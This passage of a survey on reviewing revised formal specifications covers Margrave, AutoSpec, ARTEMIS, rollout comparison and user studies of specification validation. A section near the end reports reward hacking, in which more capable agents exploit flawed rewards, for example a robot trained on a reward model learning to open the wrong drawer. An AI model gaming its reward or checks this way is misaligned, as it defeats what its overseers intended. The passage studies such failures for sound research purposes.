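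Often there are far too many witnesses to look at, or infinitely many. For flowcharts, Maoz and colleagues discard any witness that begins with a shorter one. They also say tools need ways to sort witnesses and pick out the most interesting ones. For class diagrams, their program limits the number of objects it considers, so finding no witness proves only that none exists up to that limit. The argument for skipping the rest of the traces is then weaker, because the reviewer has checked only some of the changes.

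### Margrave

Tools for access-control policies were already comparing the meanings of policies about five years earlier. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) describe a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears. "How do you know what else changed", they ask. Their tool, Margrave, lists the requests for which the old and new policies give different results.

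Margrave turns the old and new versions of a policy into decision diagrams, graphs that branch on yes-or-no facts about a request (such as whether the user is a student or whether the action is "assign") and end in a decision. It then merges the two diagrams into one that ends in pairs of decisions, old and new, so it can list, for example, every request that went from "deny" to "permit". Comparing two versions of a real conference manager's policy, with 50 such facts, took 2 milliseconds.

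The running example is a university's policy on grades. Faculty may assign and view internal and external grades, and students may receive external ones. Someone then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave finds eight kinds of request that the new policy permits and the old one did not. In each, a teaching assistant, who may or may not also be a student, assigns or views an internal or external grade. Four of the eight involve external grades, which teaching assistants were not supposed to assign or view.

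Fisler and colleagues had also written formal properties of the policy, such as "no student can assign external grades", and used them to look for faults. They report that reading the differences closely was enough to find most of the same faults. They did the reading themselves, on their own example, so the result is weak evidence about how well a busy administrator would do. One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to write the properties first. *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, a set of slides on the tool, lists "prefer examples to proofs" among its principles.

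Margrave can also check a property of the change itself, such as "this edit did not affect external grades". People who couldn't write down everything a policy should do can often say what a particular edit should leave unchanged. For the charging robot, the operator might say that the new clause should only remove traces. A program can check that without showing anyone an example.

Policies are easier to compare than robot behaviours, because a request is a single event and Margrave can cover every combination of facts. Current tools still work this way. The policy language Cedar comes with a program that checks whether one policy permits any request that another does not, and returns such a request if there is one. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses this program to check machine-written policies against limits that a reviewer has approved.

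They also give an example of a fault that no such comparison can find. A musician wants to let members of her band download an album. If the system records only that a user's role is "band member", the policy lets members of every band download it. No request written in those terms separates her band from the others, so a reviewer has to find the fault by checking the vocabulary itself. Similarly, if "at the charger" is true of a robot anywhere in the charging room, no trace written in those terms can show whether the robot is plugged in.

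### AutoSpec

AutoSpec's revisions can never allow anything new, so the half of the comparison that covers newly allowed behaviour is unnecessary. Ambadkar and colleagues presented AutoSpec at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The user supplies a SpectRL specification, a learning algorithm and a success rate p that the agent should reach, and AutoSpec then runs without further input.

It first converts the specification into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a set of states, called a region, and each edge u → u′ is the task of getting from region u to region u′ without leaving the edge's safe states. A trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when it follows a path from the start of the graph to its end and completes every task on the way.

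The learning algorithm trains a separate policy for each edge. When a policy succeeds with probability below p, AutoSpec records some of the policy's runs and tries four procedures, from the smallest change to the largest. It retrains after each one and keeps the first revision that raises the success rate above p. Here b is the edge's target region and c is its set of safe states.

1. SeqRefine shrinks both. The new target is b ∩ ConvexHull(states in b that the runs reached). The new safe set is c \ ConvexHull(the last k states of each run that ended outside c). The convex hull of some points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. On a flat map, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.
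2. AddRefine takes the midpoint of each successful run and requires the agent to pass through the convex hull of those midpoints, as far as it lies within c. This splits one long task into two shorter ones.
3. PastRefine looks for a flat boundary between the starting states of successful runs and those of failed runs. The task may then begin only on the successful side.
4. OrRefine looks for other regions that already have an edge to the target, and adds a route through one of them.

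#### Why the revisions are refinements

Ambadkar and colleagues prove separately that each procedure is sound. Since the graph and the specification allow the same trajectories, they only need to show that any trajectory satisfying the new graph also satisfies the old one.

SeqRefine puts the new target inside b and the new safe set inside c, so an agent that completes the new task has also completed the old one. AddRefine doesn't change the safe set, so a path from u to the waypoint and on to u′ is still a safe path from u to u′. PastRefine only removes starting states. OrRefine requires both legs of the detour to stay within the original edge's safe states, so the detour is itself a safe path from u to u′, which the old specification already allowed. The agent gains only an intermediate stop to aim for.

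AutoSpec does not always find a helpful refinement. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that no method for finding one could be both sound and complete, because whether a policy meets even a simple reachability requirement is undecidable for general continuous environments.

#### What the revisions achieved

In the earlier nine-room example, AutoSpec located the trap from the starting states of failed runs. In another version, one room of the goal region is blocked, and agents that head for it get stuck. Successful runs reach only the accessible part of the goal, so the convex hull of the states they reach excludes the blocked room. The success rate rose from 15% to 85%.

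The table shows this and three similar tests, each in a nine-room building with one fault.

| Procedure | Fault in the specification | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine (target) | Goal region includes a blocked room | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine (safe states) | Shortest path uses a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | Route too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | Some starting states cannot lead to the goal | 40% | 80% |

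These tests set p at 0.99, high enough that every gain would be visible. None of the four reached it, so they show how much each procedure helps but don't show a loop stopping once it has met its target. For the first two rows, soundness makes the gains meaningful, because an agent that reaches the smaller goal, or stays within the smaller safe area, has also done what the original rule required.

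In a building with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate of a learning algorithm called DIRL from almost zero to about 60%. It couldn't help another algorithm, LSTS, which spread its training over all the edges at once and never completed some of them, leaving AutoSpec without successful runs to learn from. On randomly generated 100-room buildings, DIRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time. With AutoSpec, the rate was about 60% according to the main text and about 50% according to the appendix. AutoSpec increased total training time only from 240 seconds to about 390.

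#### What remains to review

Because AutoSpec's revisions are sound, they allow no new traces, so a reviewer has to look only at the traces a revision newly forbids. AutoSpec does not include this review, but there is good reason to add it, because the procedures remove regions where the learner failed or that it never reached, and the user may have wanted some of those regions.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels to a loading bay 10 metres wide, and all its successful runs ended in the leftmost 4 metres. SeqRefine would shrink the target to roughly those 4 metres. The right side may contain a trap, or it may be where the lorries park, and the robot has never been there because it comes in from the left and stops at the first place that counts. The recorded runs look the same in both cases, so only someone who knows what the bay is for can tell which is true. That person would need to see only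 one example, in which the robot leaves a parcel on the right-hand side, which the old specification accepts and the new one rejects.

Convex hulls can make this worse. SeqRefine collects the final states of all the failed runs and draws one hull around them. If a robot keeps failing at both ends of an aisle, the hull covers the aisle in between, and the new specification forbids it even though no run failed there. Conversely, if successful runs end on both sides of a trap, the hull of the states they reached includes the trap.

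A bad refinement can rule out behaviours the user finds acceptable, but it can't allow anything the original rule forbade. That guarantee is valuable, but the original rule may itself be wrong. If the loading bay's boundary accidentally includes a strip of pavement outside the door, both versions may allow parcels to be left in the rain. Those traces won't appear in the difference, because both versions allow them. Reviewing only what changed is therefore safe only to the extent that the original rule is correct.

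### Two ways to write "charge first"

Proving that a revision refines the old rule also doesn't show that it is the refinement the user asked for. The operator of the charging robot wants it to "charge first". As shown earlier, the strict encoding, ¬goal U charger together with the old rule, allows six traces. The obvious SpectRL version, "achieve charger; achieve goal" with the hazard avoided throughout, allows those six and also "goal, charger, goal". *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) explains the semicolon in English as a requirement to "first satisfy" one part and "then satisfy" the other, which is as ambiguous as the operator's request. Both encodings refine the old rule, so both pass a soundness check.

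Comparing each revision with the old rule may not expose the problem either, as the table shows.

| Versions compared | Traces in the difference | Is "goal, charger, goal" among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule and strict encoding | 13 | Yes |
| Old rule and SpectRL sequence | 12 | No |
| Strict encoding and SpectRL sequence | 1 | Yes |

Suppose the operator meant the strict reading and the reviser wrote the sequence. The reviewer could examine all 12 changes and rightly approve every one, because the error is in a trace that the revision should have forbidden but, like the old rule, still allows. If the operator had meant the sequence and the reviser had written the strict reading, the trace would be one of the 13 newly forbidden ones, where the reviewer might come across it.

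The reliable way to expose the ambiguity is to compare the two revisions with each other. The search described earlier runs both encodings side by side and finds the trace "goal, charger, goal". The strict encoding rejects any trace that starts at the goal, while the sequence accepts this one because the robot reaches the goal after visiting the charger. No shorter trace distinguishes the two. The program can then ask the operator one question: may a robot that starts at the goal go to charge and come back?

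This disagreement matters more than one trace in 64 suggests. Over ten steps, the sequence allows 52,905 traces and the strict encoding allows only 28,501 of them, so they disagree on 46% of what the sequence allows. The short trace is the simplest of these many disagreements. But the program can find it only if a person or a program has written down both readings.

### Choosing among many candidate revisions

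With two candidates, one answer is enough. A language model can easily produce hundreds, and then it matters which examples the user sees.

#### LTLTalk

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LTLTalk, a tool for giving instructions to a simulated robot. The user types a command and steers the robot through one example of it. LTLTalk treats every action in the example as necessary, so it can use versions with some actions missing as negative examples, without the user having to provide any.

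In one example, the command is to take one red item from a particular square. LTLTalk generates four candidates: pick one red item there, pick one item of any colour, pick every red item, and cross a wet tile before picking every red item. It then shows the robot picking up a green triangle, the only item in the square. The user rejects this, which rules out the second candidate. Next, the robot takes one of two red items without crossing a wet tile. The user accepts this, which rules out the last two candidates and leaves only the correct one.

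Here the program creates the surroundings as well as the behaviour. The user's example fit both "one red item" and "every red item", so LTLTalk had to put a second red item on the square to distinguish them. The same problem arises when someone revises a robot's rule in one building and two versions differ only in situations that have not yet occurred there.

Most of the tasks that Gavran and colleagues tested needed fewer than four questions. But LTLTalk chooses a trace that separates the two most likely candidates, and each answer may rule out only one candidate, so with n candidates the user may have to judge n − 1 traces.

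#### ARTEMIS

In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce that number. Their tool, ARTEMIS, turns engineering requirements in English into temporal logic. It does not start from an old formula, but choosing among candidate formulas is the same problem as choosing among candidate revisions.

ARTEMIS picks the trace t that makes

min(number of candidates that allow t, number that forbid t)

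as large as possible. If the user accepts t, the candidates that forbid it drop out. If the user rejects t, those that allow it drop out. When half the candidates allow the trace, either answer removes half of them, so ten answers can be enough for 1,000 candidates.

It also keeps the traces small. A language model first splits the requirement into parts and writes several readings of each in a restricted form of English that has a fixed translation into logic. The user checks that the parts preserve everything in the original sentence. ARTEMIS then shows traces about one part at a time, using formulas that leave out variables belonging to the other parts. For example, in one aviation requirement, the system "shall latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions. This wording doesn't specify when the pull-up starts or how long it lasts, and the model produced nine readings. The user sees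 only whether the pull-up is on or off at each step, with no sensor limits or failure flags. Three traces are enough to narrow the nine readings to one, whereas choosing traces pair by pair could have taken eight.

Mendoza and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with LTLTalk on 218 real requirements for ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces for any requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. The average saving was smaller, with LTLTalk needing 1.74 times as many traces over all requirements and 2.52 times as many when there were more than 10 candidates. ARTEMIS traces contained 3.33 variables on average. Finding good traces took the computer about 19 seconds on average and over 40 minutes in the worst case, which is reasonable given that it saves an engineer's time.

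A trace cannot always halve the set of candidates. If no two candidates have a trace in common, rejecting a trace removes at most one of them. Mendoza and colleagues show that the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates for all but a vanishing fraction of candidate sets. But they count every possible set equally, and readings of the same English sentence are hardly a random set. Their tests are better evidence, because the number of traces did grow with the logarithm.

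In the tests, a program rather than a human user accepted or rejected each trace. It followed a formula that an expert had approved, so every answer was right. Error-free answers favour a method that discards half the candidates after a single answer, since one wrong answer can discard the correct formula. The traces were also limited to 20 steps, although they averaged about three.

A bigger limitation is that the right formula has to be on the list. For 31 of the 218 requirements (14.22%), the language model had not produced a plausible candidate after 1,000 attempts. Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' own formulas to the lists before comparing the tools, so the figures of 11 and 93 measure how quickly a user can find a good formula once somebody has supplied one. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and newer models would probably miss fewer. But distinguishing examples can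 only choose between readings already on the list, so a user who answers every question correctly could still end up with a wrong formula.

#### Searching every formula up to a given size

Roy and Huang deal with missing candidates by listing every LTLf formula up to a given size, which can produce 5.1 million formulas. Their program keeps one formula as its current guess, looks for a trace that satisfies only one of the two when the guess is compared with another formula, and asks about it. Each answer removes every formula that conflicts with it. The program drops formulas equivalent to the guess without asking a question.

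In the tests, the program compared its guess with every remaining rival and identified all 36 target formulas. After an initial sample of ten traces, it needed 6.2 further answers on average, or 2.5 when a model of the environment ruled out impossible traces. So a few questions can be enough even when the list is huge. These answers too came from a simulated teacher that knew the target, and the list would still omit any target larger than the size limit.

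The teacher can also give hints in words. In one example, a robot must deliver each object it picks up before picking up another. The hint that a delivery should follow a pickup reduced the total number of labelled traces from 20 to 16. A wrong hint never stops Roy and Huang's program from finding the target if the program uses hints only to decide which rival formulas to try first, but it can if the program uses them to exclude formulas.

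### Placing a new rule in a network configuration

Network engineers face a version of this problem whenever they add a rule to a router. A router checks its rules from top to bottom and follows the first one that matches, so the effect of a new rule depends on where the engineer puts it, even if the rule is clear on its own.

Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, built a prototype called Clarify for this situation. A language model writes the new rule, a verifier checks it in isolation, and a third component works out where it belongs in the list of existing rules. In their example, the new rule accepts routes to a certain block of addresses that carry a certain tag, and an existing rule rejects all routes that originate from network number 32. Clarify constructs a route that matches both rules and shows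 the user that the new rule would accept it if placed at the top of the list, but that the old rule would reject it first if the new one were placed at the bottom.

The method assumes that every route is handled either as before or by the new rule, so only routes that match the new rule can change. The program collects the existing rules that overlap with the new one, picks the middle one, and asks about a route that matches both it and the new rule. The answer shows whether the new rule belongs above or below the middle rule, and the program repeats the process on the remaining half. With 100 overlapping rules, seven questions would be enough.

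Mondal and colleagues also examined 237 access lists in a large cloud provider's network and found that 69 had at least one pair of overlapping rules that gave conflicting decisions, and 48 had more than 20 such pairs. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access lists had conflicts, or 18.6% excluding cases where one rule makes an exception to a broader one. An engineer who adds a rule without checking therefore has a fair chance of changing something unintended, whether or not they use a language model.

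The prototype is much more limited than the algorithm. It can place a rule only at the top or bottom of the list, and it can't yet handle edits that delete or modify an existing rule. Those edits lack the property that makes the search so short, because they can affect routes that no new rule matches. Mondal and colleagues tried the prototype on a small invented network, and the trial took 17 questions in all.

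## The case for reviewing simulated runs

In the tools described so far, a program picks a finished behaviour and a person accepts or rejects it. Another view is that experts such as train dispatchers or warehouse managers find more mistakes when they can watch a model run and interfere with it.

Kamburjan and Stromberg (2019), in *Tool Support for Validation of Formal System Models*, argue for reviewing simulated runs, based on their experience with a model of German railway operations. One way to validate such a model is to ask an expert what should happen in a scenario, such as how late a train will be after a fault, and compare the answer with a run. This works only for simple scenarios, because it is hard to predict how a fault will spread through a network. Experts can more easily look at a picture of the tracks and trains and say whether the situation makes sense. The researchers'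 tool, VisualisierbaR, draws that picture and lets the expert pause the run, introduce a fault or give a train an order, and then continue, so the expert can see what happens when, for example, two faults coincide. Kamburjan and Stromberg did not compare the two methods in an experiment, so their evidence comes from their own projects.

### Animating a formal model

Animating a formal model means running it one step at a time, with a person making the choices the model leaves open. The model consists of a state and a list of events, each with a condition that determines when it can happen. At every step, the tool shows the events that are currently possible, the reviewer picks one, and the tool computes the next state. If the model enforces a rule, the reviewer can notice when an event is missing from the options shown, as well as when a bad one is included.

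Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed (2021), in *Validation Obligations*, distinguish animation from two other ways of running a model. Translation turns the model into an ordinary program, but it works only if at most one event is possible at a time. Simulation lets users add their own code where an animator gets stuck, but the runs may not include every behaviour the model allows.

The best-known success of animation involves hybrid level 3, a new design for the European train control system. It divides each section of track into virtual subsections and works out which are free, partly from the positions that trains report by radio, so that more trains can use the same track. The requirements document describes the rules as a state machine and illustrates them with written scenarios. In 2017 a team of engineers turned the rules into a formal model, animated it, and then used it to control real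 trains in a field demonstration. Mashkoor and colleagues report that the work uncovered around 40 issues in the requirements document, which led to updated versions of it.

Some of these issues appeared when the engineers replayed the document's own scenarios. In one, a subsection should have become "free", but the animated model marked it "unknown" because a rule referred to the timer of the wrong section of track. The engineers also steered the model into a dangerous state in which a train lost radio contact and moved on to a subsection that the system still showed as free. A following train could then have received permission to enter that subsection.

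Visualisation let people who did not know the modelling language follow the runs. The display could show a train's actual position alongside the system's estimate of it. A railway expert could therefore act as a tester, and Mashkoor and colleagues call the visualisations "extremely useful" for helping such experts understand and correct the issues.

The figure of 40 includes ambiguities that the engineers found just by writing the rules down formally, such as a term that the document used in two senses. They also used automatic checks, so the figure does not measure what people find by watching runs. Other teams modelled the same design with different methods, some of them concentrating on proofs, but Mashkoor and colleagues do not compare how many issues each method uncovered. The case shows that animation can expose serious faults in a real specification, but not that it works better than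 judging well-chosen traces.

### Validation obligations

A run that an expert approves may no longer be possible after the next revision. Mashkoor and colleagues proposed validation obligations to keep track of this. The name follows "proof obligations", the statements that engineers must prove to show that a model is consistent. The engineers on the train control project, which came before the proposal, found that managing changes to the model without such records was cumbersome and error-prone.

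In *Validation-Driven Development* (Stock, Mashkoor and Egyed, 2023), an obligation records a requirement, the model that should meet it, a validation task such as animation or model checking, and the task's parameters. A program can carry out some tasks alone, but others need a person, for example to watch whether a car's indicator lights blink as expected. The engineer picks a requirement, writes the obligation, changes the model to satisfy it, checks that the model is consistent, and then runs the task. If an older obligation now fails, the new requirement may conflict with an earlier one.

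Their first example shows why a person should still look at a run. The requirement is that a lift will eventually reach floor 2, but the obligation is written as F G (x = 1), which means that the lift eventually reaches floor 1 and stays there forever. The 1 is presumably a slip, but a lift that goes to floor 1 and stops would pass the check without meeting the requirement. A person watching the run would see the lift stop at the wrong floor.

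Which obligations need rechecking after a refinement depends on what changed. Suppose the engineers model a lift's floors first and then its doors, whose behaviour depends on the current floor. If they change how the floors work, they must recheck every obligation about the doors that uses the current floor. An obligation that concerns only the buttons stays valid. If they only add detail to the doors, Stock and colleagues expect the obligations to stay valid in a language with a strict notion of refinement, such as Event-B.

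In the later paper *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B*, Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor (2025) are less optimistic about Event-B. They point out that its standard refinement preserves guarantees that nothing bad happens, but not guarantees that something good eventually happens. For example, a vending machine that takes coins and never serves a drink counts as a refinement of one that serves drinks, because it does nothing that the original could not do. Engineers therefore had to repeat much of their validation after every refinement or put it off until the end.

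Their solution is a stricter check that also compares what each model refuses to do after a trace. The greedy vending machine fails this check because, unlike the original, it refuses to serve after taking a coin. Under certain conditions, a model that passes keeps a counterpart of every trace the old model had, so the expert's earlier approvals still apply.

This helps when a revision is supposed to add detail without removing any behaviour, but not with a rule such as "charge first", which is meant to remove traces. For such a rule, the reviewer can replay the runs that people approved earlier and look at the ones that no longer work. *Trace Refinement in B and Event-B* (2022) describes a tool that does this kind of replay by adapting a trace recorded on an abstract model to run on a more detailed one. If a run fails, either the operator meant to forbid it or the revision contains a mistake.

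### Recording what happened inside a run

An animation shows a person each state in turn, but the person may not see what caused a change. *Trace-Based Execution-Level Observability of VDM-SL Specifications* (Oda and Chang, 2026) describes a tool that also records the causes when a model written in VDM-SL, an executable specification language, is run. It stores the initial state, every change to a variable, and the start and finish of every operation, as a tree in which each operation contains the events that happened inside it. The user can step forwards and backwards through the tree, go into an operation or return to whatever started it, and turn any part of the recording into a diagram.

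Their example is an automatic door that opens when a sensor detects a person, stays open until a countdown timer runs out, and then closes. The diagram of one run contained an unexpected loop, in which the door was in the state "open, motor halted, no time left" twice. The second occurrence was correct, because the timer had run out. The first was an error. When the door had just opened, the model halted the motor before setting the timer to two, so for an instant the door was fully open with no time left. Oda and Chang fixed this by making the two changes happen together.

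The loop was not necessarily a fault, and someone watching only the door would have seen nothing wrong. But a rule such as "close whenever the door is open and no time is left" would have behaved differently before and after the fix. A recording lets the reviewer see such behaviour and return to the same run after a revision. Oda and Chang record individual runs without trying to cover all possible behaviours, and they have not tested the viewer on users.

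### Reviewing a revision from rollouts

A robot's designers often have no formal model of its surroundings, only a simulator or the robot itself. They cannot use a solver to generate realistic traces, so their examples come from rollouts, which are recorded runs of a trained policy. A rollout shows the reviewer the behaviour that the policy's training favoured, whereas a person running an animation can choose any event that the model permits.

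A review of a revised specification could go as follows:

1. Train one policy under the old specification and another under the new one, with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training. Repeat this with several random seeds, because two policies can differ by luck alone.
2. Run both policies from the same starting states.
3. Wherever they choose different actions, let each continue from that state for a few steps and record both continuations.
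4. Rank these pairs by how much the disagreement matters, and drop pairs that look alike.
5. Show the top pairs side by side. Let each run finish, and add the verdict of both specifications on the complete run.

The middle three steps come from DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that Amitai and Amir (2021) presented in *I Don't Think So*. One policy controls the run, and at every state the program checks which action the other would take. When the actions differ, the second policy takes over for five or ten steps, depending on the task. The program then returns to the point of disagreement, and the first policy continues. The policies swap roles after ten runs because the leading policy determines which parts of the environment the runs cover.

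To rank a disagreement, the program compares the last states that the two policies reach after splitting:

importance = |V(last state of the leader) − V(last state of the other)|

Here V is the sum of the two policies' estimates of how good a state is, rescaled to be comparable. Comparing where the policies end up removes trivial disagreements. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place, the disagreement has zero importance.

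Because this ranking relies on the policies' own estimates, it can miss problems that neither specification covers. If neither specification mentions dropped parcels, neither policy's estimate falls when a parcel is dropped, and a clip of the new policy dropping one may rank too low for the reviewer to see it. The verdicts in the last step help the reviewer work out why the policies behave differently. If both specifications accept both runs, the difference comes from training or chance, not from a change in the rule for those runs.

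### What the user studies found

Before DISAGREEMENTS, the usual method was to pick important moments for each policy separately. The standard algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, shows states where, by the policy's own estimates, the choice of action makes a large difference. Two good policies may share the same important moments and act the same way in them. Their clips then look alike even if the policies differ elsewhere.

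Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to pick the better of two computer players of Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three players averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs, people who saw clips of the disagreements chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. Several people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best player was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. In a second study, 45 people judged which of two simulated drivers cared more about factors such as speed or distance from other cars. The advantage was less clear in this study, and one set of disagreement clips misled people because it happened to show a driver on an empty lane.

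Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied a task closer to reviewing a revision. The 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. A program then replaced the agent with whichever ready-made policy best matched the corrections, and most participants had to decide whether to keep the new one. They had been told that an update could make the agent worse. What they saw before deciding depended on their group:

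- One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections.
- Another saw them on a random board.
- A third saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.
- A control group saw no comparison, and the program adopted the update automatically.

When an update made the agent worse overall across the 18 test boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The agent had often improved on that board and got worse elsewhere. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the comparison they saw, so asking reviewers whether it was helpful would not have shown which comparison led to better choices.

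The result is encouraging, but the program found the most revealing board using the true score, which the participants also knew. Someone checking a new specification has no true score. If they had one, they could compare the two policies without any clips. They would have to choose boards using a substitute, such as the policies' estimates or the disagreement between the two specifications. Solomon and colleagues did not test how much of the benefit would remain with a substitute.

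Other recent tools give the reviewer more control or context. *InterPReT* (2026) lets users choose any starting situation and watch the policy run from it, alongside a short English description of the features the policy uses. For teams of agents, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with a new kind of summary and 3.1 with a baseline. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared whole groups of behaviours instead of pairs. Their feedback produced better policies in seven of ten sessions, too few to be statistically significant.

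People reviewing clips also need to know how often the runs succeed and fail. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a language model reviewing several rollouts paid too much attention to vivid failures, so its method shows the model one typical run with counts of successes and failures. That study did not involve people, but the hopping frog suggests they can make the same kind of mistake.

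### What a policy does and what a specification allows

People watching a robot tend to work out what it is trying to do. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants mostly explained a robot's behaviour by the costs and trade-offs it seemed to weigh. A reviewer who sees a good run is therefore likely to conclude that the rule behind it is good.

An agent can behave correctly in every simulated run and still have learned the wrong preferences, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose an agent can reach three states, and its user prefers A to B and B to C. If the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B, it still goes to A, and every run looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions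 directly, across a broad range of possible moves, instead of comparing the policies they produce.

A faulty revision can go unnoticed in the same way with the charging robot. Suppose the charger again fills the only doorway to the goal, and the reviser adds the charger clause but accidentally drops "reach the goal". The old policy already drives from the corridor through the charger to the goal, so it satisfies the new rule from the start. If training continues from that policy, the new rule gives no reason to change it. The reviewer then sees two identical clips, although the new rule would let the robot stop at the charger forever. Training the new policy from scratch might reveal the mistake, since nothing would train the robot to leave the charger. A reviewer could also drive the robot by hand in the simulator while a program reports whether each rule accepts the run. This would restore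 some of the freedom that animation gives, but the reviewer would still have to think of stopping at the charger.

#### When a better optimiser finds the loophole

A harmful behaviour that a rule permits may not appear until the policy is capable enough to find it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with flawed reward functions and varied the agents' capabilities, for instance with larger models or longer training. More capable agents often scored higher on the written reward and lower on the intended one. In some cases the behaviour changed abruptly once the agent passed a certain level of capability, so a reviewer who had approved a weaker agent's rollouts would have had little warning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects such cases from many areas of AI, concludes that optimisers can exploit every freedom a task leaves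 open.

Watching the success rate is not enough to catch this. It can rise and then collapse during training, as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) illustrates. It can also keep rising while a particular failure becomes more common. In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images of each attempt. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When they trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task, only successes rose. On a physical robot, training with the reward model raised successes from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

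The reward model looked accurate because most failures were obvious. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Training favours higher-scoring outcomes, so it would favour opening the wrong drawer over fumbling, which scored far lower.

This also makes some loopholes predictable. Luo and colleagues can predict which failures will become more common by checking which ones in the untrained policy's rollouts score better than the runs they compete with. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more stacks made with the wrong cube. Those stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

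Their reward model gives a score and a specification gives a yes or no, but the same idea should apply. A reviewer could collect rollouts from early policies, keep those the new specification accepts, and look for any that a person would reject. Further training is likely to produce more of these. The method works only if the early policy sometimes finds the loophole. The robot, for example, already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of its attempts before the extra training. To see permitted behaviours that no early policy shows, the reviewer still needs traces from a solver, which requires a model of the environment.

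#### When the training is at fault

A bad rollout can also come from a good specification. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example in which an agent on a grid of 25 squares earns 10 points for reaching a goal and normally loses 10 for falling into a pit. If a student changes the pit's reward to either +5 or +20, the agent ends up in a pit in all ten training runs. The causes differ, because only the +20 reward makes a pit worth more than the goal.

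Going to the pit is the best policy only when the pit is worth more than 7.774 points, so at +20 the reward is at fault. At +5 the best policy still goes to the goal, but the agent never learns this because the pit is closer and falling into it ends the run before the agent can discover anything better. Jueng could work this out because the grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, but reports first misreading the +5 case as a faulty reward. For most robots nobody can compute the best policy, and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that failed rollouts then often leave it unclear whether the reward or the training was at fault.

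A yes-or-no specification resolves part of this ambiguity, because a program can check the bad run against it. If the specification accepts a run that the reviewer finds unacceptable, it is too loose, regardless of how well the training went. If it rejects the run, the cause is still unclear. The policy may need more training, or the specification may be unsatisfiable or, like the coarse ones that AutoSpec repairs, too hard to learn from. A well-trained policy avoids whatever the new specification forbids, so its rollouts cannot show that the specification wrongly forbids something useful. The old policy's rollouts can show this, but only for behaviours that the old policy used.

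## The case that people cannot validate specifications reliably

All the methods described so far leave the final judgement to a person, but two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, suggest that people are bad at this. In the first, participants read specifications and decided whether each was valid. In the second, some participants also had to produce example behaviours before deciding, and they did hardly any better than those who only read.

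### Reading a specification and predicting its plans

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 people from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 specifications out of a set of 60, and each specification came with the starting positions for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a red agent, and the red agents never moved. Participants chose between three answers:

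- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because it allows a plan that loses.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

The team showed the specifications as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar notation cannot explain most of the errors. The length and nesting of the formula made no significant difference either, although even the longest formula had only 49 symbols.

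Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to approve an affirmation bias, and suggest that people may have stopped searching once they found one winning plan. They also reanalysed the trace questions from the earlier surveys of LTL misconceptions and found a similar pattern, in which people had more trouble with traces that broke a formula than with traces that satisfied it. Wrongly approving a specification is the more dangerous error in a safety review, because the behaviours people overlook are the ones that cause harm.

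Experts did only slightly better, and their scores varied widely. Scores rose only weakly with familiarity with formal methods (correlation 0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were a little more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore not help identify which reviews to distrust. Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods researchers rarely check specifications by hand, and that people trained in auditing or quality assurance might be better at it.

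### Making participants produce examples

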